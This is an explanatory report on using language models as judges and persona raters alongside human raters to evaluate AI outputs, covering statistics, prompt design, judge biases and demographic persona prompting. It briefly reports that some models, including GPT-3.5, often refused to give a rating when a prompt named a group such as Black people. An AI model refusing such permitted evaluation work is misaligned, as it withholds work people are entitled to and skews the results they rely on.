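# Using language models as simulated raters to supplement human evaluation of AI outputs

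## What is a simulated rater, and why use one?

A simulated rater is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to rate an AI system's output in place of human raters or alongside them. Developers and researchers use simulated raters to evaluate a system's answers faster than people can. A model can rate thousands of answers in an afternoon, but its ratings may differ from the ones people would give, and collecting more of them does not reduce the difference.

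### How people rate AI outputs

A human evaluation starts with a set of items, each usually a user's prompt together with the system's output. The evaluator picks a criterion, such as helpfulness or safety, and a scale, which may be yes or no, one to five, or a choice between two outputs. Raters read and rate the items, and the evaluator reports an average, such as the share of outputs rated helpful. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this figure a system quality estimate.

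In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, answering "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers excluded 19 raters, some of whom had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters for each conversation. Most rating projects use three to five, which is too few to show whether, for example, older and younger people see the same reply differently.

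Hiring one ordinary rater costs little, but the cost adds up over thousands of conversations. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024) paid people on the recruitment site Prolific £2.75 each to spend about 13 minutes reading four chatbot conversations and comparing them in pairs. At that rate, getting one opinion on each of 10,000 conversations would take about 540 hours and cost nearly £7,000, and the developer would have to pay again for the next version of the chatbot.

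Experts are slower at comparing outputs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents. People from the relevant occupation compared the results without being told who or what had produced each one, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The headline results use nine comparisons per task for each model, across 220 tasks.

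A larger budget does not solve every recruitment problem, because some raters drop out and others never sign up. In the Prolific study, 16 of the 215 people did not finish. Guerdan and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may opt out of rating highly sensitive content, so the missing ratings can be concentrated in the conversations a safety team worries about. They also cite evidence that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site, are younger and more educated than the general public. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers across age groups, but their final pool had 49 raters from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older.

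### Judges and persona raters

Simulated raters come in two main forms. A judge gets an item to rate and a criterion. Its prompt might contain a user's question, the chatbot's reply and an instruction to score the reply's helpfulness from 1 to 10. A persona rater also gets a description of a person, perhaps a 67-year-old woman who left school at sixteen, and an instruction to answer as she would.

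Social scientists already use personas to simulate people in surveys and experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that list a respondent's age, gender and education, and more elaborate ones that include a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. Some researchers hope to use personas to study groups that are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities. A developer who cannot find enough older raters can quickly prompt a model to respond as one, but would have to test whether its ratings match those of older people.

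### From a 2023 experiment to standard practice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave model judging its usual name and its first systematic test. They collected six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and about 3,000 votes on which answer was better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 to make the same kind of comparison. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human voters.

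Those percentages became the standard argument for model judging, but they overstate agreement a little. They exclude ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons on the first-turn questions. When all the comparisons are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random answers would agree 33% of the time. The judge still did about as well as a second person, though a second person is not a very reliable guide on this task. Agreement also depended on the gap between the two competing models, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. All three judges are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

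Even so, the method spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on computer-generated text from four research conferences. Fewer than 1% used a model as judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period studied. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge's ratings with human ones. The researchers used language models to read the papers and checked 110 by hand. On whether a paper used a judge, the models' pooled answers matched the human ones 95% of the time.

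Language models now also grade work that would otherwise need expert graders. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They do not consider it a full substitute for experts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scores its own version of GDPval entirely with a panel of model judges. Another of its tests, built on long office projects, uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for head-to-head comparisons, partly so that no one model family grades all of its own work, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models support language teaching, 221 practitioners in 45 countries reviewed the tasks and marking criteria, and a model judge then marked the responses.

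*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls automated grading "increasingly central" to evaluation. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Most of the papers in Yang and colleagues' survey did not include this check.

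### What 200 human ratings can tell a developer

Suppose a chatbot that answers health questions has had 10,000 conversations, and its developer can afford to have people rate 200 of them, answering yes or no to whether the chatbot was helpful. Suppose also that the true figure is 70%, meaning that users would answer yes for 70% of conversations if the developer asked about every one the chatbot has.

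The target population is the raters and outputs that the developer wants to learn about, here the chatbot's users and their conversations with it. The source sample is the raters and outputs for which the developer seeks human ratings, here the 200 conversations and whoever takes the job of rating them. Even if the developer picks the 200 conversations at random, the raters in the sample may differ from the chatbot's users. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while the raters come from a crowdwork site.

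Even if the 200 raters are typical users, their ratings will still not give exactly 70%. One batch of 200 might give 67% and the next 74%. The variance of an estimate measures this scatter from one sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many samples, and a larger sample does not remove it. If all the raters are a bit too generous, an estimate from 20,000 of them will still be too high.

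A confidence interval turns the scatter into a range around the estimate. For a share p from n ratings, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p at 70% and n at 200, the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The "95%" describes the method rather than this one range. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. If a method for producing 95% intervals has coverage of 60%, its intervals are not valid, even if they are narrow.

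The interval from the human ratings is valid, but it is too wide to reveal a change to the chatbot that raised the true figure from 70% to 73%. The developer would need 800 ratings to halve its width.

The developer then runs a judge over all 10,000 conversations, and it labels 78% of them helpful. The same formula gives an interval from 77.2% to 78.8%. It is about eight times narrower than the one from human ratings, but it misses the true rate by eight points. Its coverage is practically zero because the judge's bias would recur in every repetition.

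High agreement with individual raters does not rule this out. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 15% of conversations. If half of those errors are too lenient and half too strict, they cancel and the average is right, but if all of them are too lenient, the average is 15 points too high. An agreement rate like the one Zheng and colleagues reported would be the same in both cases. It also does not show whether a model reproduces the ratings of one particular group, such as older women.

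### Replacing, filling in, or helping to estimate

The developer could drop the human raters and report the judge's 78%. That figure is right only if the judge's errors cancel out across the whole target population, which the judge's own ratings can't show. Hullman and colleagues conclude that evidence of a good match in one setting cannot rule out systematic bias in another. They cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the original main effects. But depending on the model, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with human subjects. Developers are most tempted to replace human raters where human ratings are hardest to get, which is also where they are least able to catch such errors.

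A more cautious developer might keep the 200 human ratings and let the judge fill in the other 9,800. But the human ratings make up only 2% of the total, so including them moves the average from 78% to about 77.8%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach imputation and warns that its conclusions may be invalid because it treats predictions as real measurements.

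The remaining option is to base the estimate on the human ratings and use the simulated ones as an auxiliary signal, or extra information to help make the estimate more precise. Their usefulness depends on their correlation with the human ratings, which measures how closely the two sets rise and fall together from item to item. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a straight-line prediction from one set doesn't help in guessing the other.

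A simulated rater's bias is separate from its correlation with human ratings. A rater that scores conversations out of 100 and always lands exactly ten points above the human score is wrong about every conversation, but its scores correlate perfectly with human scores. Once the developer has found the ten-point gap on a few conversations that people have also rated, they can subtract it, and 10,000 simulated scores are then as good as 10,000 human ones. A rater that ignores the conversation and says "helpful" at random 70% of the time can match the human average by luck, but its ratings contain no information about which conversations went well.

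In practice, simulated raters fall somewhere between the two. For this use, the model's ratings need only be informative, because the developer can measure their error against the human ratings and correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to make this correction so that the confidence interval is valid whichever model supplies the predictions; a more accurate model makes the interval narrower. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, similarly recommends that researchers who simulate survey respondents also collect answers from at least some real people, so that the simulated ones "amplify, rather than fully replace, human subjects".

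The correction depends on who the real people are. If the health chatbot's 200 raters are young crowdworkers, the developer learns how far the judge's ratings are from those of young crowdworkers. That gap may be quite different for the older women who use the chatbot. Guerdan and colleagues developed their method for this situation. It combines persona ratings, which they treat as "informative yet imperfect", with human ratings from a source sample that does not match the target population.

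## How is a rating obtained from a prompted model?

To get a simulated rating, a developer writes a prompt, sends it to a model and turns the reply into a number. Decisions at each step affect how closely the number follows human ratings, even when the model and the item being rated stay the same.

### What goes into the prompt

A judge's prompt usually contains the item, a criterion, a scale and an instruction about the form of the answer. The prompt in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) is typical. It contains a user's instruction, the response to rate, a reference answer that deserves full marks, and a rubric that states the criterion and defines each score from 1 to 5. It also contains an instruction to write feedback followed by a fixed marker and a whole number, so that a program can find the score. A persona rater's prompt also includes a description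 of a person.

Yamauchi and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.67. This fell to 0.64 without the reference answer, 0.59 without the rubric and 0.49 without either. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell further, from 0.64 to 0.35. Describing only the top and bottom scores worked at least as well as describing all five. GPT-4o repeated its scores almost as consistently without the rubric and reference answer as with them, so a developer who only checked whether the judge gave the same score twice would miss the drop in correlation.

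Much longer rubrics can make different models agree more often. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents of decision rules and worked examples (over 300 lines for harassment). With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations. With the long ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each disagreed with Opus 4.6 on fewer than 3 per 1,000, though the small GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often. The test compared whole documents, so it does not show how much the worked examples contributed.

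Berlin and Swanda wanted labels that follow a written policy. A developer may instead want to know what patients find helpful, and models that all follow the same policy could agree with one another and still differ from the patients.

No rating scale works best for every dataset and model. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small model, and each scale worked best at least once. Choosing a scale using some human-rated items worked better, when tested on other human-rated items, than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

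### One item at a time, or two

In single-item scoring, the model rates each output separately. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. A developer who wants to know what share of a chatbot's replies are helpful needs single-item scores, because the better of two replies may still be unhelpful.

Comparing two responses directly can reveal differences that scoring them separately misses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. On 3,662 tied pairs in which the reference ratings favoured one response, direct comparison produced a winner 98% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

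However, a forced choice produces a winner even when two responses are nearly equal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave paired responses average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but often changed their verdict when asked repeatedly which was better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, changed pairwise verdicts more often than single-item scores.

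Whether a judge is more accurate when comparing two responses or scoring each one separately may depend on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when comparing pairs and 88.0% accurate when scoring responses separately, while smaller models often did better with separate scores.

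### Written scores and option probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A developer can get a rating by letting the model write a score or by reading the probabilities of the possible scores directly.

Suppose a judge rates one of the health chatbot's replies from 1 to 5, and its probabilities for the five scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The mode, or most probable score, is 4. The mean weights each score by its probability:

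$$1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.20) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.25) = 3.7$$

If the developer instead samples a written score, the model will write 4 on 40% of tries and 1 on 5%. A second reply might have probabilities of 0.10 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 5. Its mode is also 4, but its mean is 4.3. Taking the mode hides the difference between the replies, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency between judges' scores and comparisons.

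The same method works for yes-or-no questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, and does the same for no:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q_{\text{yes}}}{q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{no}}}$$

Here each q is one of the two sums. A reply with a value of 0.95 and one with 0.55 would both most likely get a written "yes", but using the probabilities preserves the difference between them.

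Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the mode of the score probabilities across four models and several prompt formats, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, the mode left 17% of pairs tied, and the mean had 72% accuracy on those pairs. Liu and colleagues also found that the mean agreed better with human rankings in most of their runs. However, these are probabilities of the model's next token, so a probability of 0.40 for a 4 does not mean that 40% of people would give a 4.

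Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but may leave out some ratings on a 100-point scale. If a service returns no probabilities, the developer can ask the model the same question many times and average the answers.

### Many draws from one model

Averaging several answers from a model improves its correlation with human scores. Yamauchi and colleagues drew five scores for each response and averaged them. For GPT-4o, the average had a correlation of 0.67 with human scores, compared with 0.64 for the single most likely answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.64. The average also did better than the median or a majority vote, because it can fall between two whole scores.

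But further draws only bring the average closer to the model's own mean. In the example above, a single sampled score has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 1.1. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1.1/√n, about 0.5 for five draws and 0.11 for a hundred. If the developer treats those hundred draws as a hundred raters, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 3.9. If patients would rate the reply 3.1 on average, the interval excludes the patients' average. The draws all come from one model and one prompt, so they don't reflect the different histories that a hundred patients would have.

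### Panels of several models

Using different models removes some of this dependence, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, whose majority answer counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

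$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here φ̄ is the average correlation. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of pairs.

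Panels are still useful because a developer can't tell which model is best without human labels, and a panel reduces the risk of picking a poor one. Human labels can also improve the panel itself. Liu and colleagues used them to learn how much weight to give each of six small models on each item. This raised the panel's rank correlation with human scores from 0.30, with equal weights, to 0.38. Over a larger set of tests, the weighted panel beat its best single model by 0.04 on average.

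Letting models argue seems to make their bias worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge pairs of answers and another criticise its verdicts. Working alone, a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its verdict on 77% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. After one round of criticism from DeepSeek-V3, it kept its verdict on 59%. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree, so part of the drop may be noise rather than a stronger preference for one position. Bias increased less when another model read several independent verdicts and chose one or wrote its own.

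### Reasoning before rating

Many prompts ask the judge to reason step by step before giving a score. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, this made almost no difference to the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's scores when the prompt included a full rubric and a reference answer, but it raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49 when the prompt included neither. Reasoning can also remove information from the option probabilities, because once the model has written an argument for a 4, nearly all the probability goes to 4. When Wang and colleagues used the mean to score responses, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

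The reasons people had for their ratings might be more useful, but rating projects seldom record them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer these reasons in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. They asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, to rate each human-rated item 16 times, and kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the human score. They call this chain an inferred thinking trace.

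The researchers first used these traces to train a small model with eight billion parameters. Its average rank agreement with people, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Training on the scores alone resulted in 0.19. They also had a model turn the traces into clearer rating instructions, which raised the average agreement of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 with people from 0.32 to 0.36. On one task, judging how engaging short stories are, the new instructions made the four models agree less with one another but more with people. The researchers suggest that the old instructions may have caused the models to make the same error.

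A matching score is weak evidence that the trace contains the human rater's actual reasons. On a five-point scale, 16 random guesses would include the human score 97% of the time. The gains show that the traces are useful for training and for writing instructions, whether or not they reflect how any rater thought.

### Recurrent errors

Judges often respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure 12 such biases (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026). They started with pairs of responses in which people had chosen the better one. For most biases, they then gave the worse response a misleading advantage, such as extra length or a citation, or told the judge that most people preferred it. For position bias, they moved the better response from first place to second. The table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts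 that became wrong.

| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Attractive formatting | Majority opinion | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
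| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

All six models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The table also leaves out changes in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

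The direction of a bias can differ between models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers with extra words and found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. Formatting had a larger effect. When the same content was presented as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time on the same pairs. Two readers are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

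Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. A model might rank its own answers highly because they are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds in simpler comparisons. Comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer makes that explanation less likely.

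### What reduces the errors

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik tested this method alone and combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear gain.

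Swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell because every disagreement became a tie, and no tie could be correct. Reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. It also weakened that model's preference for formatted text, though most of the preference remained. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them.

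Developers who can retrain the judge can also train it on pairs in which the worse answer has one of the misleading features. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after similar training without those pairs. Accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed at about 72%. The training and the test covered the same 12 biases, so the result does not show that the judge would resist a new one.

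## Does describing a person make the model rate as such people do?

Adding a description of a person to the prompt often changes a model's ratings, but it does not reliably bring them closer to the ratings of people who fit the description. The match improves for some groups and worsens for others, including some that developers often struggle to recruit. Showing the model how a particular person rated earlier items works somewhat better.

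### Simulated survey respondents

The idea comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person backstories stating a person's demographics, gave them to GPT-3 and had it answer survey questions as that person. They called this silicon sampling. A model's training text does not contain the same mix of people as a country's population, but a researcher can choose backstories that give the simulated sample that mix.

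Describing a person to the model works only if its answers for each backstory reflect the attitudes of people who fit that backstory. "Out of One, Many" named this property algorithmic fidelity and reported evidence of it for GPT-3 on US political surveys.

Later results have varied by topic. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work by Maier and colleagues on 57 surveys about personal-care products. Their simulated respondents ranked products by how likely people were to buy them, and these rankings matched human rankings about 90% as well as people's second answers matched their first. The same paper cites a test on a European survey, in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results differed widely between questions.

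Persona raters apply the method to AI outputs. The health chatbot's developer could describe mostly older women so that the mix of simulated raters matches the chatbot's users, but the ratings would need to match those of real older women just as closely.

### Early tests on ratings

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets of texts that people had labelled for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or stance on an issue. Their prompts gave a rater's gender, race, age, education and politics. Adding these descriptions changed up to 80% of a model's labels and raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

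The gains probably did not come from knowledge of the people described. The researchers knew the real raters' characteristics for only two of the datasets. On those, accurate descriptions raised InstructGPT's accuracy at predicting an individual's label from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. For the other five datasets, the researchers reused descriptions of the toxicity raters. Although these described the wrong people, they still raised the accuracy of another model, OPT-IML, from 58% to 64% on a set of news comments. Taking a majority vote over five different prompts may have helped by itself.

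Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*) had nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. With no group in the prompt, the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming Black people in the prompt made GPT-3.5 better at predicting Black raters' offensiveness ratings and had no effect on GPT-4, but it made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models, including GPT-3.5, refused fairly often to give a rating when the prompt named a group such as Black people.

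### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

Sun and colleagues compared each model with a group's average rating, which hides disagreement within the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared models with the full spread of a group's ratings. Its data came from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which combined ratings from several earlier projects and included each rater's gender, age, race and education. The study used 43,402 of these ratings, from 971 people who judged on five-point scales how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were or how polite work emails were.

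The 23 models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Anyone can download them, and all are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model rated the texts first without a description and then with descriptions that gave one characteristic (such as "Black") or two (such as "Black" and "woman"). The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five answer options with the shares of people in the group who had chosen each option.

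Their similarity score uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For a model's distribution p and a group's distribution q on a scale with K points, the distance is

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

The two inner sums are running totals, the shares of ratings at or below point k. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when one distribution lies entirely at the bottom of the scale and the other entirely at the top. Dividing by K − 1 and subtracting from one gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

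$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

One of the Reddit comments swears about laws on women's bodies and the old, "pseudo-religious" men behind them. Four men, four women and Llama 3.1 70B rated how offensive it was. The last column gives the mean rating, with the five-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rater | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
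| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Llama, no description | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Llama as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Llama as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

For the men, the running totals at the first four points are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. When Llama rates as a man, its totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91.

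The women's totals are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, and Llama's totals when answering as a woman are 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. The gaps between the two sets add up to 1.30, which gives a score of about 0.67.

Men's and women's ratings of the comment had the same mean, but the men's clustered in the lower middle of the scale while the women's split between its two ends. Comparing averages would miss this difference. When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which left little for the very offensive end of the scale, where other women's ratings fell.

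Both descriptions still improved the match in this case. By the same formula, Llama's distribution without a description scores 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. Eight people and one comment are too few for a conclusion, so the researchers averaged the change in match over about 268,000 pairs of text and group for each model.

### Whom models match without a description

On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.01 in the score is equivalent to moving 4% of the probability by one point. When given no description of a person, base models, which have learned only to continue text, scored on average 0.089 higher against White raters than against Black raters. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one point.

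Averaged over the three tasks, every model's ratings were also closest to those of people with a college degree, and about equally close to men's and women's. These patterns varied by task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less. Even so, leaving out the description of a person does not give a developer an average person's ratings or prevent the ratings from favouring one group.

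### What the description changes

Adding a description improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Developers nearly always use instruction-tuned models as raters, so the result for those models is more relevant to them.

The average change for instruction-tuned models was near zero, but changes for individual groups were larger and went in both directions. Descriptions of White people and of men brought the ratings slightly closer to those of the people described, while descriptions of Black people, Asian people and women moved them further away. The largest loss for a single characteristic was 0.033, for Black raters.

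Most of the harm occurred on offensiveness, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.035 each for Asian raters and for women. For Black women it was 0.087, equivalent to moving 35% of the probability by one point. None of these groups had a loss on politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as a gain for majority groups and a loss for minority groups. That fits their results for race but not for education, where people with at most a high-school education gained and people with graduate degrees lost.

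Instruction tuning seems to be a cause. Eleven of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and the average effect in the base versions was positive for every group. The comparison cannot show which part of the later training is responsible.

### Stereotypes and missing variety

A description can exaggerate a real difference between groups or introduce one that does not exist. For each group, the table shows how far the group's mean rating was from the mean of all raters and how far the description moved the instruction-tuned models' mean rating, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

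| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: people | Politeness: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but describing an Asian rater made the models rate them as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the description triggers a stereotype about what the group finds offensive.

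A description may improve a model's score without capturing how the group differs from other people. Without descriptions, the models gave the emails a mean politeness of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58. Most descriptions raised the models' ratings, which helped because the ratings had been too low for everyone. A developer could correct that general error without describing anyone. Only five of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

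Persona raters can also miss disagreement within a group. Older women disagree about what is helpful, so a model that gives the same answer for every older woman misrepresents the group, even if that answer is the most common one. The instruction-tuned models in this test concentrated their probability on one or two options. They averaged 0.27 on a measure of spread that runs from 0 for a single answer to 1 for equal probabilities, while the base models averaged 0.92.

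*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which the correct split between two answers was 70% to 30%. An instruction-tuned model chose the first answer in all 200 replies, but gave the correct split when asked for the distribution. Running a persona rater more times may therefore not recover the missing disagreement.

### Wording, model size and small groups

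The wording of the prompt might explain why persona prompting did poorly. Beck and colleagues found that when the prompt included a description, a paraphrase with the same meaning changed up to 35% of a model's labels. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated their test as an interview in which the simulated person states their own characteristics. The results for instruction-tuned models got worse by 0.020 on average, and the effect became negative for all 16 groups. Another wording might still do better, but a developer would need ratings from the group in question to find it.

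In the same test, larger instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings more closely overall (the correlation between the logarithm of model size and the score was 0.85), but size had practically no relation to the benefit of adding a description of the person (0.016). The larger models were better at judging the texts, which helped with every group, but no better at capturing how one group differs from another. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

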